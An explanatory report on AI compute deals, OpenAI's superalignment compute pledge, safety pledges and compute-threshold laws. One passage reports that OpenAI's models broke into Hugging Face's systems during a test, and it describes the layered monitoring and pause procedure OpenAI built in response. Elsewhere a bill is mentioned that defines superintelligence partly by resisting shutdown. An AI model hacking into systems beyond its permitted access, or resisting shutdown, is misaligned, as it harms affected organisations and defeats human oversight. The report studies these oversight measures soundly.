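AMD used its own shares to attract OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to secure up to six gigawatts of AMD capacity, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. They covered 160 million AMD shares, worth more than $26 billion according to Kumar. OpenAI therefore gains if its supplier prospers, which is the reverse of Anthropic's case, where the suppliers gain if Anthropic prospers.

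### What happened to Nvidia's $100 billion

Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 covering at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. OpenAI planned to have the first gigawatt running in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to finalise the details within weeks.

In November, Nvidia warned shareholders in a quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI (Newsio, 2025). Kress told investors on 2 December that the companies still hadn't completed one (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had by then announced $500 billion of orders for its newest chips, but Kress said this total excluded the OpenAI deal, so Nvidia was not yet counting the 10 gigawatts as sales (Deep News, *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal*, 2025).

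The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the plan was on hold. On 1 February Huang told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would consider funding rounds one at a time. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would instead buy up to $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in a larger funding round. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that on 25 February Nvidia was still "finalizing" an agreement and warned again that it might not be completed.

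In March, Huang said that a $100 billion investment in OpenAI was probably "not in the cards" because the company was going to list its shares, according to finanzen.at's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's $30 Billion OpenAI Investment Might Be the Last* (2026). Money.bg reports that Nvidia's $30 billion investment did not require OpenAI to buy its chips.

The evidence that Nvidia has paid the $30 billion is indirect. By June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) described the investment as an equity stake that Nvidia had taken early in the year. UA.News' *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion* reports that Nvidia spent $58 billion on shares in the first nine months of its financial year, up from $5 billion in the same months a year earlier. That total could include a $30 billion payment to OpenAI, but it covers many companies and isn't broken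 down by company.

In August 2026 Nvidia also guaranteed OpenAI's leases on 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio, which OpenAI will rent from SB Energy, a company that builds data centres. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy could let or sell the building to someone else, and Nvidia would generally make up any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*). For example, if the minimum were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

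Nvidia's payments under these guarantees cannot exceed $105 billion in total. This promise also shrank before anyone signed it, from $250 billion to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but might be unable to do so if insolvent, which is one of the situations the guarantees cover.

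Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 financial year, and had paid nothing under the guarantees by November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). However, *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) found from the companies' filings that Nvidia has paid SB Energy $1.5 billion in advance for shares. OpenAI is also an investor in SB Energy, which is its landlord.

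### Supplier finance or circular funding?

Nvidia defends these deals as a way to help good customers grow. Kress argued that AI developers are growing faster than their finances can support, and that they lack compute rather than demand. She described Nvidia's risk as limited and its commitments as a small fraction of the cash it expects to generate, according to Asianet Newsable. On this view, Nvidia's support is ordinary supplier finance. The developer gets chips sooner than it could afford them alone, and Nvidia takes some of the risk in exchange for shares and sales.

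Critics say Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. It spent more than $70 billion in cash on corporate deals in the financial year ending in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

In a simplified example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion and it now owns shares in the developer. If the developer attracts enough paying customers, those shares may repay the $4 billion many times over. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has given away chips that cost it $4 billion to make, and the $10 billion of sales was not evidence that customers wanted the chips.

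Nvidia's direct investments in AI developers are too small to explain most of its sales. It had invested or committed nearly $50 billion, about half of its revenue in a single quarter ($96.2 billion). But it also supports demand through its guarantees, and it is working with investment firms to raise $500 billion for companies that want to buy its chips. Google and Amazon remain among the main drivers of its data-centre sales. They can pay from their own profits, although some of the capacity they build serves Anthropic, in which both have invested.

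One way to tell the two readings apart is to check where developers get the money to pay for compute. The rise in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute up to mid-2026 suggests real demand from customers. Tracking this ratio in later years would show whether its revenue keeps up with its much larger commitments. It would also help to know what developers use the chips for. Nvidia claims in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its compute is "fully utilized" in every cloud it serves, but even if that is true, the chips could be training models with investors' money rather than serving paying customers.

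The hardest question is whether the supplier's money causes purchases that would not otherwise have happened (additionality). The revised OpenAI deal partly tests this. It did not require OpenAI to buy from Nvidia, but Mint's *Nvidia, OpenAI make U-turn on $100 billion deal* reports that OpenAI was expected to spend much of its new capital on Nvidia hardware. If OpenAI did so at normal prices, that would be evidence that its demand didn't depend on a purchase condition. The Ohio guarantees weaken this test because OpenAI has agreed to fill the 4.25 gigawatts with Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions.

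The cloud company in the FTC study that expected to resell its partner's capacity could reasonably call its investment low-risk, as long as other customers still wanted that capacity. But if demand for AI fell generally, many suppliers would be trying to resell at once. Bank loans that don't rely on a supplier's guarantee or investment would be stronger evidence, because the banks would lose their own money if demand proved too weak.

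### Why announced investment is a poor guide to future compute

Adding up announced amounts can count the same money twice. The three amounts in Anthropic's November 2025 arrangement total $45 billion, but Anthropic could use the investors' $15 billion to pay for part of the $30 billion of Azure capacity it planned to buy. A developer may instead spend an investment on staff or on another supplier's chips.

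Nvidia's three promises to OpenAI show how little the dollar amount reveals:

| Promise | Amount | Capacity attached | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent, September 2025 | Up to $100bn | At least 10 GW | Nothing, since the companies never completed the deal |
| Share purchase, 2026 | $30bn | None | Cash to OpenAI, for shares |
| Lease guarantees, August 2026 | Up to $105bn | 4.25 GW | Nothing, unless OpenAI defaults |

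The guarantees could support 4.25 gigawatts without Nvidia paying anything under them, and the $30 billion share purchase doesn't guarantee any capacity. Adding the two together as investment would give $135 billion, which measures neither the cash OpenAI receives nor the compute it will have. OpenAI has arranged to secure up to about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, including the part that Nvidia has guaranteed, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should come online only by 2028.

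## Have promises to set compute aside for safety been kept?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged that research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people would get 20% of the compute it had secured. It probably did not keep that promise to the team it created for this research. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team received far less than 20% before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. OpenAI has since described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company, and outsiders would need its internal figures to check whether it kept the pledge in that form.

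### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Aligning such a system means getting it to do what people intend. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to do this, because its existing methods relied on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves.

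The new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, then scale up the work with "vast amounts of compute". The team would therefore probably need most of its compute late in the four years, once the automated researcher existed. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

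### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never provided the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Fortune published their account on 21 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had begun reassigning the team's remaining 25 or so members.

According to these sources, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

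The sources were anonymous, and people leaving a disbanded team may have been bitter. But some feared losing their jobs for talking, and others feared losing their shares in OpenAI, whose exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. (Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and that he was changing the agreements.) Leike backed part of their account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", though he did not give a percentage.

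Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute the shortage or give a figure for the team's compute.

Five sources said that the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. In both accounts, managers could give the team's chips to other projects each quarter, and the public pledge did not prevent this.

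The team did get some compute. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model supervised a more powerful one. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The age of the hardware matters because older chips are slower. An Nvidia A100 runs 16-bit calculations at roughly a third of the speed of the newer H100. If 2% of a developer's chips were A100s and the rest were H100s, the A100s would provide only about 0.6% of its computing power.

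Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither remark addresses the claim about the team's share.

### Why the wording makes the pledge hard to test

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

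Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years. Its total use would be 4,000 units, 40 times the amount it had secured at the time of the pledge. The threefold annual growth in this example is close to the growth in power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
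|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the original 100 units, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the original chips, kept running for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The phrase "secured to date" suggests one of the smaller totals, because it ties the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Under the interpretation that gives the smallest total, OpenAI could wait until the fourth year and then provide all 20 units by giving safety researchers its entire computing capacity for less than three days.

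The word "secured" is also unclear, because developers sign contracts for capacity years before it arrives. If OpenAI had already contracted for 1,000 of the 4,000 units by July 2023, 20% of the secured compute would be 200 units. "Over the next four years" could describe when OpenAI would use the compute for safety or when its suppliers would deliver it. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

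The press reports are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge than they seem if the pledge was small and OpenAI planned to deliver most of it late. All of Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, but the team existed for only about ten months. At an even 5% of that compute a year, it should have received about 4% in that time, so the sources' claim would be true even if OpenAI were on schedule.

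The New Yorker's figure is harder for OpenAI to explain. If it means 1–2% of the compute secured in 2023, the team received 1 or 2 units instead of 4. That would be consistent with the promise only if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute near the end, and it closed the team long before then. The refused requests also count against OpenAI, because if it was only delaying the compute, it could have told the team when to expect it.

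If the reports are accurate, OpenAI therefore broke its promise to the team on every reading in the table. It could still claim to be keeping a promise to the field of research, because other teams could use the compute and the four years do not end until July 2027.

### The company-wide version

Altman restated the pledge in a post on 1 August 2024, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. He wrote that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts" in every part of the company, and that it had said so the previous July. In a letter to US senators who had asked about the pledge, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

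OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports the view that the 20% of compute was meant for several teams. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to using them in its products. However, the announcement introduced the 20% alongside the new team.

It does not support changing what the compute is for. OpenAI had promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models such as ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts" could include those existing efforts. If they already used, for example, 12% of OpenAI's compute, Altman's version would require only another 8%, and OpenAI might find some of that by relabelling other work.

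Altman's wording is stronger. It drops "secured to date", so the share seems to apply to OpenAI's current compute, which would put the pledge closer to 800 units than to 20. He also made 20% a minimum. (Windows Central summarised this as "up to 20%", which OpenAI could meet by providing 1%.) But he gave no figure for what safety work had received in the first year, although the company's quarterly budgets should have contained one.

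### The other 20%: OpenAI's monitoring system

The same percentage appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers. This extra compute is part of running powerful models, and it does not show that OpenAI gave a fifth of its compute to safety research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company built it. During a test in July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

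The system starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity every time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

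OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", although the share varies a lot between tasks. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its internal values during training. The monitoring covers training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all inference in which Astra uses tools.

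Suppose OpenAI uses 1,000 units of compute, 300 of them for monitored inference. Monitoring adds 20% of that 300, or 60 units, which is under 6% of the new total of 1,060. If only 50 units are for monitored inference, monitoring adds 10 units, or about 1% of the new total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

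eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing AI models. That would be too high even for a cluster that ran nothing but monitored inference, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of work is a sixth of the total. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, noted that the figure is not 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* similarly explained that OpenAI was not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

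Monitoring could still count towards Altman's 2024 version of the pledge, since watching models for dangerous behaviour is a "safety effort". It fits the 2023 version less well. OpenAI planned then to study automated ways of finding problematic behaviour, but most of the new monitoring compute goes to checking models as they run. The amount also depends on how much work OpenAI monitors, so if OpenAI trained fewer powerful models, it would use less compute for monitoring, even if the alignment problem were no closer to being solved.

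In remarks from that August, quoted by the blog thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and also to the new monitoring. This is his clearest statement that alignment research received more compute, but he did not say how much OpenAI had shifted or how much alignment research had received before.

OpenAI also paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Pauses like these can raise safety's share of the compute in use without adding any safety research. If safety work uses 5 units out of 100 and OpenAI pauses 40 units of other work, that share rises from 5% to more than 8%. A pledge that sets a percentage should therefore also include the absolute amount.

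### Two pledges of October 2026

Nvidia and Anthropic each made a large public pledge in October 2026. Nvidia promised computing for safety research in the UK, and Anthropic promised some of its own shares for the public good. Neither company had had time to deliver much by November, so it is more useful to compare how easily others could check whether each pledge is kept.

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | Nvidia, October 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
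|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | $50m of computing a year | 5% of its shares, and possibly more later |
| Baseline | Compute "secured to date", with no figure | None needed, because the amount is fixed in dollars | Its total shares; any increase depends on an undisclosed company value |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly minimum | Five years, in equal yearly amounts | No announced schedule for spending |
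| Recipient | Superalignment team and "many teams" | Researchers at UK institutions | A fund that Anthropic owns |
| Published evidence | No usage figures with the pledge; later press reports from insiders | The announcement | The announcement; Anthropic plans a report |

Nvidia promised $250 million of computing for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of it will go to the wider UK research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two research labs, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* dates the announcement to 14 October.

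This pledge is much easier to check than OpenAI's because it sets a yearly amount. If researchers receive only $20 million of computing in the first year, Nvidia will have fallen behind, and it cannot leave most of the pledge until the fifth year. The recipients also work outside Nvidia, so a professor whose chips never arrive can complain publicly without risking a job or shares at the company. OpenAI's researchers would have risked theirs by complaining.

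Nvidia will provide the computing through partner cloud companies in Britain, so the amount of computing depends on the price it uses for their chips. At $2–3 per chip-hour, $50 million would rent between 1,900 and 2,900 H100s for a year. To verify the pledge, someone would need to know the type of chip and the number of chip-hours as well as the total in dollars. The sum is about a thousandth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

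Nvidia has dedicated the computing to safety and security, but some of the labs it named also do other work. SOFAIR explores new designs for open-source AI and cheaper or simpler ways to build it, and BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt. Such research could make AI safer, more capable, or both. Proof that a lab received its chip-hours would not show which projects the lab used them for.

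Anthropic announced on 18 October that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, or help workers affected by AI. The pledge does not involve compute and is not specifically for safety research. The transfer was subject to shareholder approval, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

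The commitment is clear about the initial 5% but not about possible increases. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline that the company had yet to disclose, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports. Even with a known baseline, the rises could be counted in two ways. For example, Anthropic might grow from a baseline of $1 trillion to $3 trillion. If each step is 50% of the baseline, Anthropic passes four steps, at $1.5, $2, $2.5 and $3 trillion, and the fund could hold 13% of the shares. If each step is 50% above the last one, it passes two, at $1.5 and $2.25 trillion, and the fund could hold 9%. Anthropic has said it will publish the thresholds, but the board could still choose not to add shares when they are reached.

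Anthropic will own all of the fund, which Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. Moving the shares there would therefore set them aside without giving anything to anyone outside Anthropic. The public would benefit only when the fund spent or gave away the money, which could be years after Anthropic completed the 5% transfer. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, and it plans to publish a report on its public-benefit work. To show that Anthropic had carried out the pledge, that report would have to include how many shares the fund holds, how much it has paid out and to whom.

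## Which limits on compute or spending could advance commitments affect?

No law in the United States or the European Union capped an AI developer's total compute or investment in December 2026, and there is no sign of such a cap elsewhere. The laws in force set compute thresholds that help decide which developers must test their models, publish safety plans or report to a regulator, but they don't limit how far a developer may exceed those thresholds. The strictest compute caps are only proposals, such as a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

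An advance commitment can make a developer subject to reporting requirements sooner if the law counts compute that the developer plans to use. A compute cap could leave a developer paying for chips it isn't allowed to run. An allocation floor would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to a purpose such as safety research or serving customers, but neither EU nor US law contains one.

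### The laws already passed

| Law | What it counts | Period | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations to train one model | The model's whole training | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations to train one model, plus revenue above $500m for "large" developers | The model's whole training; the previous calendar year for revenue | Coverage can begin once training starts, if the developer intends to use enough compute |
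| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | From 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The count continues across calendar years, so a developer can't reset it by pausing training.

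Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, explains why the duty to notify the European Commission can begin before training ends. Training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. The recital does not create a separate duty to report purchases or allocations.

It is less clear when a developer knows enough to have to notify the Commission. Suppose it signs a contract in 2026 for 100,000 H100s from January 2028. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days. The contract makes it very likely that some model will pass the threshold, but Erben and colleagues found that a developer may not plan that model until a year or less before training. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission asks developers to estimate total compute before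 the main training run begins. The duty to notify therefore probably starts when the developer plans a particular model, long after it signs the contract.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers planned compute more explicitly. According to the text published by the legal site Counsel Stack, it applies to a developer that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. The same 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the developer plans a 60-day run, SB 53 covers it from the first day instead of the thirtieth. A developer that has bought the chips and written the plan but not started training is not covered, unless it already meets the definition because of an earlier model.

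California's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers. The $500 million threshold for being "large" counts revenue, not investment. A start-up could therefore raise $10 billion, spend it all on training and avoid these duties as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The state later replaced this spending test with a revenue test like California's. Both states apply the revenue test only to large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would instead have required a company to have revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer at all.

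Signing a compute contract or accepting an investment doesn't create a duty under any of these laws, so Anthropic could double its $900.9 billion of commitments without taking on a new one.

### What the US bills would restrict

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main bills would regulate models and developers' conduct rather than ration compute.

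The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the amounts are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers would be measured against these amounts on the first day of every month.

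Only money "paid or incurred" counts as spending, so signing a contract adds nothing by itself. For example, a developer might sign a contract in 2026 for training capacity costing $1 billion a year from January 2028. If it has enough revenue and no other development costs, it becomes large on 1 January 2029. But if the supplier demands the first $1 billion upfront, the developer could become large in 2026, more than a year before it uses any of that capacity.

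The spending must also be attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. Because this list includes safety evaluations, a developer couldn't reduce its total by labelling a training run as an evaluation. But the list doesn't include serving customers, so a developer might reduce its total by attributing more of the cost of its shared chips to that use.

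The bill is less clear than SB 53 about whether it covers a training run in progress. It applies to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, without SB 53's wording about compute the developer intends to use. On day ten of the 60-day run, the developer could argue that its model was not yet a frontier model. A regulator could reply that this reading would leave the words "initiated the training of" with no effect. Adding "or intends to use" to the definition would make clear that it covers unfinished runs.

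Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would exempt smaller developers as large training runs became cheaper and more common. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and officials would need a new law to bring those models under the Act.

The strongest power in the bill applies to individual models. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could stop a training run for which a developer had reserved chips, but the developer could still use the chips for something else.

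Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a lower compute threshold and a financial test that is easier to meet. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives both dollar figures as annual amounts. A company with $10 million of revenue and $2 billion of research spending a year would meet this test, but it would not be "large" under the FRONTIER Act, which requires companies to meet both a revenue and a spending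 threshold.

Neither amount limits what Anthropic or anyone else may spend. The framework would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Under the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to CNA, a halt would require an imminent and foreseeable danger that the model would cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.

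Several other bills also use size to choose whom to regulate, or define dangerous AI by what it can do:

| Bill | Who or what it covers | Main requirement or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Government testing before release |
| S. 5601 (September 2026) | Pentagon suppliers with contracts of at least $100m that spent $1bn on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did | Security reports to the Pentagon |
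| SAFE AI Act (proposed July 2026) | AI models, and software meant to bypass their safety controls | Testing led by a federal standards agency; a ban on the bypass software |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence, defined by abilities such as resisting shutdown | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |

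Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 2025 testing bill, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the Pentagon bill. S. 5601 counts only spending in the three years before the Pentagon contract begins, so a company that has promised to spend $50 billion next year could still be below the threshold.

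The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would affect developers' commitments most. It sets no limit in operations or dollars, but a developer that had reserved chips to train its next model would have to find another use for them until the new agency existed.

Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes a bill from four senators that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce transparency rules for certain AI companies. Other Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described that measure as unlikely to become law, because President Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

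An older Senate bill, S. 5616, sets its threshold by computing capacity instead of training operations. The text on GovInfo covers a data centre if its machines together have a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which about 100,000 H100s would reach with 16-bit numbers. Such a threshold applies once the chips are installed, even if nobody has decided what to run on them, so it comes closer to regulating an advance commitment than a threshold for training runs does.

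### A speed limit measured in days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting the pace of AI development instead of compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build more capable successors. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to develop the next one.

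The wait would apply to the use of a finished model, regardless of how many chips its developer had bought. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 60 to 90 days of compute costs about $6.5–9.7 billion, so the company would have a strong reason to use its chips for customers or other research during the wait, and its contracts would allow this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

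Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and argued that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A fixed wait limits progress less if each new model brings a larger improvement. It also doesn't cap total compute, so a developer could end the wait with many more chips than it had at the start.

### The chip quotas of 2025

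The US government came closest to a multi-year compute cap in January 2025, when the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Eighteen close allies were exempt from the limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from importing the chips.

Each of the other countries had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's rating in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

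989 × 16 = 15,824 units per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

A single total for three years lets a country carry over any allowance it doesn't use. A country that imported nothing in 2025 could still import all 50,000 chips in 2026 or 2027. A country could also import them all in the first year.

Companies that met security requirements could get more chips. One type of approval let a company install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. The limit was cumulative and rose over time, so a company could use any unused allowance from earlier periods but could not use a later increase early.

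The largest cloud companies could qualify for a percentage limit instead, with no more than 7% of their worldwide AI compute in any one quota country. This limit grew as a company bought more compute elsewhere. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in a quota country, and if it bought another million for its American data centres, it could put 140,000 there.

These quotas applied to exports, so a purchase contract did not guarantee that the chips could enter the country. An operator that had ordered 20,000 H100s a year for 2025 to 2027 would have needed 60,000 in total, more than the basic quota for the whole country. Because the quotas limited countries rather than developers, an American developer could still buy any number of chips in the United States.

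The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so the quotas were never tested. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

Lau and colleagues report that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which lawmakers circulated in November 2026, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them remotely. Such a ban could prevent a Chinese developer from using capacity it had already contracted for abroad, but it would not limit the total compute the developer could get from other chips.

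### An international ban on large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, have drafted much stricter limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the US and China with two thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit on 100,000 H100s |
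|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | About 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring | About 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited | No upper limit |

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting a limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute.

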